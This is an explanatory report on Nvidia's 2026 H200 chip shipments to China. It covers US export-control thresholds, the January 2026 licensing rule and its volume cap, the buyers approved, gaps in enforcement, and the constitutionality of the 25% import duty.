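# Nvidia's 2026 AI chip shipments to China: terms, negotiations and market effects

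## What Nvidia sold to China before 2026 and how it lost the market

Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips on which most large AI models run, began delivering its H200 chip to Chinese companies in the summer of 2026, under export licences from Washington and import approvals from Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 21 August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reported on 7 September that each had received 10,000 chips, and described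 the deliveries as Nvidia's way back into a country where it had almost no market share left. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

Nvidia once dominated China's AI chip market but lost it over three years. The US government kept lowering the technical limit on chips that could be sold to China, and Nvidia kept designing weaker chips to comply. Eventually, the Chinese government steered its own companies away from the chips Nvidia could still sell them. Understanding this history requires some knowledge of what an AI chip does and how US officials measure it.

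### Computing power and memory bandwidth

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. To use the model, a computer multiplies the weights by other numbers that represent the user's text or image, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer of weights. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they do thousands of these multiplications at once. Training builds the model by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model for users.

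A chip's computing power is the number of calculations it can do per second. Its memory bandwidth is the speed at which numbers travel from its memory to the circuits that calculate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, treats computing power as the usual bottleneck in training and memory bandwidth as the usual one in inference. In training, the chip works on many examples together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations. In inference, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights again for every token. The circuits finish their calculations early and sit idle until more weights arrive from memory.

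A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so it takes about 15 milliseconds to read the whole model, which it must do for each token. This limits a single user's answer to roughly 68 tokens per second. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, reads at 4.0 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 57 tokens per second. The H20 therefore reaches five sixths of the H200's speed on this task with less than a sixth of its computing power.

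Real services answer many users in one pass, which shifts some of the burden back to computing power. How many users fit into a pass depends on how much memory the chip has. Khan and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B. On the H100, the H200's predecessor, the model leaves little memory for the working data the chip stores for each user's conversation. The H200 has the same computing power but nearly double the memory, and it handles up to twice as much traffic.

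### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, rates chips by a number called total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the control list entry for advanced chips, as reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

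TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for numbers with a decimal point). The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

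If a chip's number formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. It counts only "dense" speed, whereas Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. For the H200, this doubles the advertised figure.

The H200 datasheet from Nvidia (2023) lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which a footnote says assumes sparsity. Half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A news comparison, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, gives 15,840, which matches rounding 989.5 up to 990 before multiplying.

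Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368. The speeds are almost certainly dense, though the article does not label them that way. If they were sparse, they would have to be halved, which would make the H200 thirteen times as powerful as the H20. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the gap at a little over six times.

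Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, the family that includes the H200 and H20. Nvidia quotes 36,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, with sparsity, for a board of eight B200 chips. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity and dividing by eight gives 2,250 TFLOPS per chip. Multiplying by the 16-bit length gives each chip a TPP of 36,000. The eight chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, or 8 each (Nvidia, 2026).

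| Chip | Generation | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Hopper | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. Switching to it therefore makes a large difference for a company that wants to train models, but less of a difference if the company only wants to run them.

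Blackwell's advantage over the H200 is harder to measure. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's TPP. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, does 13,500 TFLOPS on dense 4-bit numbers, a format Hopper chips cannot calculate with. Under the highest-value rule, this gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H200's. The extra performance is useful only if developers can tolerate the rounding errors of 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025, Khan and colleagues knew of no leading company that trained large models with 4-bit arithmetic, so they preferred to compare the chips at 8 bits.

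They also argue that the power of a single chip is the wrong measure, since a buyer can link up more of the weaker ones. They estimate that the H200 offers about 70% of the B300's training power per dollar and a similar amount of memory bandwidth. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as having 30 times the H200's inference performance. Khan and colleagues attribute that figure to comparing a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for Hopper, and found near parity in cost for many kinds of inference. At the time, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. The comparison is now somewhat dated because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is going into full production. Rubin's preliminary figures (17,500 dense TFLOPS at 8 bits) work out to a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's.

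### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China for the first time. It explained a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it feared China would use them to modernise its military, design weapons and run surveillance systems. The restrictions covered chips roughly as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020, or more capable.

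The 2022 rule restricted chips based on both their processing performance and their interconnect speed, the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by introducing the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower interconnects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to the rules that this was legal. But BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had banned.

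In October 2023 it therefore dropped the interconnect test and put a test of performance density in its place. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's modern logic circuits. It is a stand-in for how advanced the chip is, and it let BIS reach weaker data-centre chips without also catching a lot of old ones. Under the new thresholds a data-centre chip needed a full licence for China in either of two cases:

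- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 5.92 or more

For chips in a band below these, exporters had to notify BIS and wait for an answer. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Applications for a full licence to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to approve them. BIS also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so that a company could not avoid it by having the chips delivered to a data centre abroad.

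### The H20

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold. At that TPP, it also needed more than 740 square millimetres of logic circuits to keep its density below 3.2. An obvious way to meet both limits is to remove computing power from a very large chip without reducing its area, and the H20 does have 41% fewer cores than the full H100. Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in February 2024, at around $12,000 each.

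Nvidia did not have to cut the H20's memory, because the 2023 thresholds for finished chips contain no limit on bandwidth. BIS later restricted the export of high-bandwidth memory as a separate product, but that control does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor. The H20 could therefore carry 96 gigabytes of fast memory and still go to China without a licence. Khan and colleagues call the chip highly competitive on price for some kinds of inference. ECIPE, a trade policy think tank in Brussels, considers it a perfect match for the approach of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models had shown how much well-designed software could get out of limited hardware.

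In April 2025 the Trump administration closed this gap too by requiring Nvidia to get a licence for the H20, and shipments stopped. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, the two properties that the 2023 thresholds had left out.

Three months later the administration changed its mind and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales to China, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025, as an unusual condition of the licences, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip, the MI308. At the H20's early price, that would have come to about $1,800 per chip. ECIPE interpreted the reversal as a bargain in which the United States could offer a limited amount of hardware and China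 could offer rare earths and access to its market, not as a change of strategy.

Nvidia had very little revenue to share because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. By the end of the year, regulators had also banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia chip weakened for China. Khan and colleagues report that the official purpose was to promote domestic alternatives.

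McGuire does not believe this was the main reason. China was so short of computing power, McGuire argues, that any American chip would have helped, so the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. Later events count somewhat against this explanation. The United States did offer a much better chip, but in November 2026 Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports of it, according to Ya Libnan. McGuire could still be right if Beijing was holding out for Blackwell.

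But the H20 episode also gave Chinese officials a simpler reason for caution. Washington had allowed the chip, blocked it and allowed it again within about a year and a half. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's survey of Chinese commentary on the H200, presents the H20 as the clearest proof that Washington can grant access and then quickly withdraw it. Companies that build their data centres around a foreign chip need to know that they can buy more of them, and they had no such assurance with the H20.

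In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. The figures are Huang's own, and he was lobbying Washington to loosen the controls at the time, but nobody seriously disputes that the share fell. According to McGuire, China had brought in 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Huang's figure of zero refers only to Nvidia's sales. Chinese companies still had the chips they had bought earlier, and the rules let them rent American chips through cloud services. US prosecutors were also pursuing people who had tried to smuggle H100s and H200s into China.

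### The announcement of 8 December 2025

By then Nvidia was hoping to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. President Trump rejected the sale in November 2025, shortly after a summit with Xi Jinping that produced a trade truce, and said the most advanced chips would stay with the United States.

On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25%. The H200 is an older chip than the B30A but has 20% more memory bandwidth. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export to China. Its TPP is more than three times 4,800, the level at which a chip needs a full licence regardless of its density. The announcement did not change any regulation, so applications to ship the H200 to China still faced the presumption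 of denial until BIS issued a new rule in January 2026.

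## The conditions of the US export licence

The January rule let Nvidia avoid the presumption of denial if it certified nine things about the chip, the buyer and the American market. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), takes up six pages of the Federal Register. BIS released it on 13 January and put it into force two days later. It did not first invite public comment, which the law does not require for export controls.

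Every sale still needs a licence. If the exporter provides the certifications, BIS and the other reviewing agencies judge the application on its merits and can still refuse it. Otherwise, the old presumption of denial applies. An exporter can apply before certifying if it commits to file the certification before the chips leave the country.

BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimates its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to submit. Gathering the evidence takes longer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note to exporters, warns of "a price to be paid to collect the information needed" just to apply.

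### Limits on the chip

A chip qualifies only if its TPP, the US measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS counts bandwidth to memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so moving memory off the package does not help a chip qualify. The bandwidth limit closes the loophole that Nvidia had used with the H20.

The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, which were presumably set higher to allow AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example. Blackwell's B200 exceeds both limits. The B30A, which Trump had turned down, would exceed only the TPP limit, with a TPP of around 27,000.

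The rule also applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia cannot design another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

The exporter must report in its application the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, amount of memory in the package and peak power use. It must explain any change to these figures since the chip's launch. It must also tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, which matters for the volume cap.

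### American supply and the volume cap

Nvidia must show that selling to China will not delay any order for its advanced chips, including Blackwell, from a customer in the United States beyond normal lead times. It must also certify that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. (Foundries make chips to other companies' designs.) Nvidia can easily certify this for H200s already in stock, but less easily for new ones, because each uses production capacity that might have gone to a chip for an American data centre.

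The cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what customers in the United States have received for use there. BIS measures both quantities in computing power:

units exported to China × TPP ≤ ½ × units shipped in the US × TPP

Both sides of the formula refer to the same model, so the TPP cancels out and Nvidia must sell two chips in the United States for each one it sells to China.

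If ten Chinese buyers each order 75,000 H200s, the total is 750,000 chips, and Nvidia must already have shipped 1.5 million to American customers. If each orders 100,000, the Chinese total is 1 million and the American total must be 2 million.

The count of US sales runs from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the licence application, so Nvidia can include every H200 it sold there before the rule existed. This makes the cap fairly generous for an older chip that sold well. But the US count stops growing once American customers move to newer models, while each further shipment to China still adds to the Chinese total.

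BIS counts only chips for use in the United States towards the sales total that sets a product's cap, so an H200 that an American cloud company installs in a data centre abroad is excluded. H100 sales should not count towards the H200's total either, because BIS identifies a product by all five of its reported specifications, including memory, which differs between the two chips. A chip that Nvidia made only for China, as it did with the H20, would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales.

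The rule sets a cap for the product as a whole but no limit per buyer. The per-buyer figures of 75,000 and 100,000 come from reports and records of individual licences.

### The buyer and its customers

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade blacklist) or subject to certain US sanctions. The exporter must also confirm that no one on that list or under those sanctions, and no military or military-intelligence user, will get remote access to the chips.

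Remote access needs conditions of its own because many of the likely buyers are cloud companies. They own the chips and rent out computing power to customers, who may be anywhere. BIS calls this infrastructure as a service. It deals with it in several steps:

- The exporter obtains a description of how the buyer screens its customers and sends it to BIS.
- The exporter gives BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in, or belong to companies from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
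- The exporter verifies that a buyer that rents out computing power will not hand over the weights of any AI model trained on the chips to a user whom the licence does not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- The exporter verifies that such a buyer will not give prohibited users remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

For a company like Alibaba or Tencent, the list would have to include every Chinese customer it plans to give access to the H200s. A cloud provider's customers change over time, but BIS did not set a schedule for updating the list.

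Many Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the licence's condition on weights would stop a cloud company from doing this with a model it had trained on licensed H200s, because the people downloading it are not on any list. The condition applies only where the buyer or end user rents out computing power, so a company that kept all its H200s for its own use could apparently publish the weights of the same model. BIS may not have intended either result.

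The exporter must also describe the physical security at the site that receives the chips. BIS did not set a minimum standard for locks, guards or cameras, so it has to decide in each case whether the description is good enough.

### Laboratory tests

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated in its application. The laboratory can test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip. BIS lets the laboratory choose the sample, so the exporter cannot select which chips are tested.

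The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not be controlled by a company from Macau or from Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the sale except the testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

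These tests would catch an exporter that sent a faster chip under the H200's name, but they do not show what happens to the chip afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as a check on "performance and security" in the press release that accompanied the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The regulation itself requires only a check on technical capabilities and functions.

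### Exports from the United States only

Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips shipped by any other route, as the law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026).

One such route is direct export from Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made. An H200 shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai does not qualify for the easier review. The chip has to enter the United States first, which also exposes it to the 25% Section 232 duty. Re-exports, or shipments of controlled chips from one foreign country to another, face the same presumption.

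Transfers within China also need a new licence. If Tencent received licensed H200s and wanted to sell some to another company in Shenzhen, it would have to apply for one, and BIS would presume that it should refuse.

The presumption of denial also covers sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to get a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one it owns in Malaysia. The drafting is odd because a company in Beijing is also headquartered in Country Group D:5, and BIS prescribes a presumption of denial for companies headquartered there. BIS added that where an application fits more than one policy, "this licensing policy" applies. It presumably means the case-by-case policy, since the rule would otherwise have almost no effect.

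Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use the chips without owning them by renting computing power from foreign data centres. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began to require licences for chips going to any data centre abroad that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bureau reviews those applications case by case.

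### Who received licences

BIS keeps licensing decisions confidential, so the first information about buyers came from leaks. In May 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reports that month also named the online retailer JD.com. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, and two other companies had since received approval for Nvidia and AMD chips.

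On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish BIS's licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) gives the exact number as 879,868, across 21 applications. The records run to 11 May 2026 and cover AMD's MI325X as well as the H200.

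EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the larger approvals by supplier:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
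| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

These entries total 572,000 chips. EconoTimes does not itemise the approvals for the remaining 308,000 or so, and it does not list JD.com among the buyers.

The table suggests a standard limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, although reported figures conflict. That number appears seven times, for companies as different as an online retailer and a ride-hailing service. Some reports give Tencent's limit as 150,000, but that figure combines its Nvidia chips with its subsidiary's AMD chips. At least in these cases, the limit seems to have applied to each supplier's sales to a corporate group.

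In August, James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. The May records do not support this figure for any buyer in the table. BIS could have raised the limit after May, or James could have rounded the same limit. The records are the better source for licences granted by 11 May.

BIS approved far fewer chips than buyers sought. Applications for Alibaba and its subsidiaries covered 948,950 chips, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), and BIS approved 75,000, about 8%. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips sought by Chinese companies, the volume cap would have required US sales of 6.8 million chips across the two models.

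The cap may already have constrained AMD, which sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. AMD's 300,000 chips in the table require 600,000 American sales of the MI325X, and Nvidia's 272,000 require 544,000 American sales of the H200. Exporters give their American sales figures to BIS in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how close either company came to the cap.

Huamani and Rugaber describe the approvals as covering exports, re-exports and transfers, though that may only be the standard wording of a licence record. If BIS did approve re-exports or transfers, it must have set aside the presumption of denial in those cases, which a presumption allows.

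### Which conditions BIS can check

BIS promised in the rule to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. How much it can confirm depends mainly on where the evidence is.

Much of the information BIS needs to check these conditions is in the United States. The laboratory measures the chips there before they are exported. BIS can use the American sales in Nvidia's accounts and the shipment records that exporters file to work out whether shipments of a chip exceed its cap. It can also compare the names in an application with the government's blacklists.

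The certifications about supply are harder to assess, even though Nvidia is an American company. BIS would have to know what a foundry would have made if it had not made H200s for China. Nvidia plans production many months ahead and can present almost any schedule as normal. An American customer whose order was late might complain, which would at least give BIS a starting point for an investigation.

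Once the chips are in China, BIS depends largely on the buyer for information. The buyer describes its own screening procedures and physical security and supplies the names of its remote users. BIS accepted this in the rule, which tells exporters to verify the conditions on cloud services "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", meaning the company that receives the chips. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

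The limits on model weights are probably the hardest to enforce. A model with 70 billion weights fits on a cheap memory stick, and the file does not necessarily show which chips trained it. Someone inside the company would have to tell BIS that the model had gone to the wrong user.

BIS has some leverage. An exporter that makes a false certification takes a legal risk, so Nvidia has a reason to question its customers closely. BIS cannot recover chips it has already allowed to be exported, but it can refuse further licences to a buyer that breaks its promises, which matters to a company that wants another 75,000 chips.

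#### The case of New Matrix

Critics have found problems with checks that should have been much easier. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had approved to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters went to its registered address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing and found an empty building with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

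New Matrix was about 17 months old and had left almost no trace of doing business. Chinese corporate records linked its owner to an investment fund, later identified as Wise Road, that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies linked to the fund, but the US government has not confirmed this. The newspaper had raised similar concerns in September about Maginfra, another approved company.

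Mast called both "fake companies" after the committee found their names in Nvidia's applications, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). He left open whether BIS had approved sales to them. An empty office does not prove smuggling, and the reports do not trace any chips from New Matrix to a prohibited user. But BIS or Nvidia could easily have sent someone to the address before any approval, and the visit would have given them good reason to ask more questions.

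The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone else as "low". That rating may be reasonable for the buyers that are large, well-known companies, but it is hard to defend for a company that the building's managers had never heard of.

#### Staff and pressure

BIS has fewer people to do the checking after losing 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Jeffrey Kessler, the agency's head, was insisting on personally examining nearly every licence application and telling companies to "simply call him to have a license approved". At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Kessler defended a request for a $215 million budget increase and described the enforcement unit as overburdened, Legis1 reports.

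The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous sources who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two of them added that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If the sources are right, the review by several agencies was weaker in practice than it looks in the rule.

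McGuire, a former US official, doubts that the Commerce Department "conducted any serious national security review". McGuire's evidence is that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That figure is correct for approvals, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips, or 31%. But McGuire refers to chips "sent to China", while the records list them as approved but not shipped.

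Being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically disqualify a company under the January rule, because BIS defined military users by reference to its own export regulations. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law. The list still gives BIS a reason to scrutinise these companies, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

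#### The department's answer

The Commerce Department replied that the January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements on license applicants". A BIS spokesperson added that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies" and that Congress had received information on both refusals and approvals. Nvidia said its review took more than half a year and led to "strict conditions and limited volumes". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

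Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, also took the figures as a sign of restraint, since BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That approval rate is good evidence that BIS limited quantities, but weaker evidence that it vetted buyers carefully, because a standard ceiling of 75,000 would produce large cuts even if no one looked closely at the buyer.

The department's reply mostly concerns what applicants have to promise. Critics want to know how BIS checks whether those promises are true, and BIS has said little about this beyond promising to "routinely confirm" them. It has not published the results of any checks on H200 buyers. Hardly any chips had shipped by mid-2026, so there would have been little to inspect before then.

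## The 25% duty and the route through the United States

The US government collects its 25% as a customs duty when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's suppliers make the H200 in Taiwan and ship it to the United States, where the importer files a customs entry and owes the duty. After the laboratory tests that the January rule requires, the exporter sends the chips on to China.

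The White House outlined this route in December 2025 and described the stop in the United States as a "security review", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress. But a laboratory in Taiwan could measure a chip's speed and memory just as well, and the briefing cites press reports that the review's real purpose is to let the government collect its money.

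### Proclamation 11002

President Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11002, and it took effect the next day. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation's text in the Federal Register, summarises the secretary's findings, including that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

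The duty covers products under three customs codes for computer units and parts. The product must also be, or contain, a logic chip that falls within one of two narrow bands:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Most of Nvidia's other AI chips fall outside both bands. The H20 is too weak, the B200 is too powerful, and the H100's memory is too slow. A company can therefore import Blackwell chips without paying this duty, whatever it plans to do with them.

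Trump also exempted H200s and MI325Xs for most uses inside the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres
- civil industrial uses outside data centres
- the public sector

The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. The exemption for a "U.S. data center" covers only very large sites, those that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. A "startup" means an "emerging growth company", a securities-law term that can include firms with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A big bank that put H200s in a 20-megawatt data centre might fit none of the exemptions and owe the duty.

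The importer claims an exemption by declaring how the goods will be used. Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a customs broker's guide, gives the example of a $100,000 shipment on which the duty is either $25,000 or nothing, depending on that declaration. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that the instructions do not specify what proof an importer needs. For similar exemptions, customs officials require documents showing how the importer used the goods.

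### No refund on re-export

Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback. Trump ruled out drawback for this duty. Otherwise, the government would have had to return most of the money once the chips left for China.

He also restricted the use of foreign trade zones, sites in the United States where companies can hold goods before paying duty. Covered chips that enter a zone remain subject to the 25% duty, which is due "upon entry for consumption", the customs term for formally entering the American market. A company might in principle avoid the duty by testing chips inside a zone and exporting them directly, without entering them for consumption. Nvidia does not appear to be relying on this, since it told investors that any H200 shipped under the programme would be subject to the tariff.

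### Why the government taxes an import

An explicit 25% export tax on chips bound for China would conflict with the Constitution's Export Clause, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." heise online's *AI Chips for China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, presents the import duty as a way around the clause. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, calls it an apparent "constitutional workaround".

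The workaround's success depends on whether a court would treat the import duty as a tax on exports. The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's ban on export taxes broadly. It struck down a tax on bills of lading (shipping documents) for exported goods and twice rejected taxes on insurance for export shipments, because these taxes burdened the act of exporting. It allows general taxes that also apply to exporters, such as a corporate income tax.

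Supporters of the duty can argue that it is due on entry, before any export. The Congressional Research Service says the duty does not cover exactly the same chips as the exports. It might apply to some chips for domestic use, as in the case of the bank, but would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China.

Critics reply that licensed H200s enter the United States only because BIS requires it. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that courts should judge the duty by its practical effect, which is to tax chips in the course of exporting them. Dong's argument is the stronger one. The overlap between chips subject to the duty and chips exported is imperfect mainly in theory, since nearly every domestic use is exempt and Nvidia's suppliers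 make the H200 in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service still considers the outcome uncertain.

Because licensed H200s leave for China from the United States, the government also lost a possible defence under the Export Clause. H20s went to China from Taiwan, so officials could argue that nobody had exported them "from any State". Dong notes that some cases support this reading, although the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

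The duty also doesn't look like a user fee, which the Export Clause permits as a charge for government services. A user fee has to reflect the service provided, but this duty rises with the value of the chips. A private laboratory does the testing and charges its own fee.

#### Section 232 and the ban on licence fees

Even if the duty survives the Export Clause, Trump needed authority from Congress to impose it. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that presidents can charge import fees under Section 232. In February 2026 it ruled that a law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does.

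The commerce secretary found that Americans depend too heavily on foreign chips, but the duty barely affects those imports because Trump exempted most chips for American use. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The timing also looks awkward, because the secretary delivered his report on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% share. Supporters can answer that the duty gives Nvidia a reason to make its export chips in the United States, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on tariffs.

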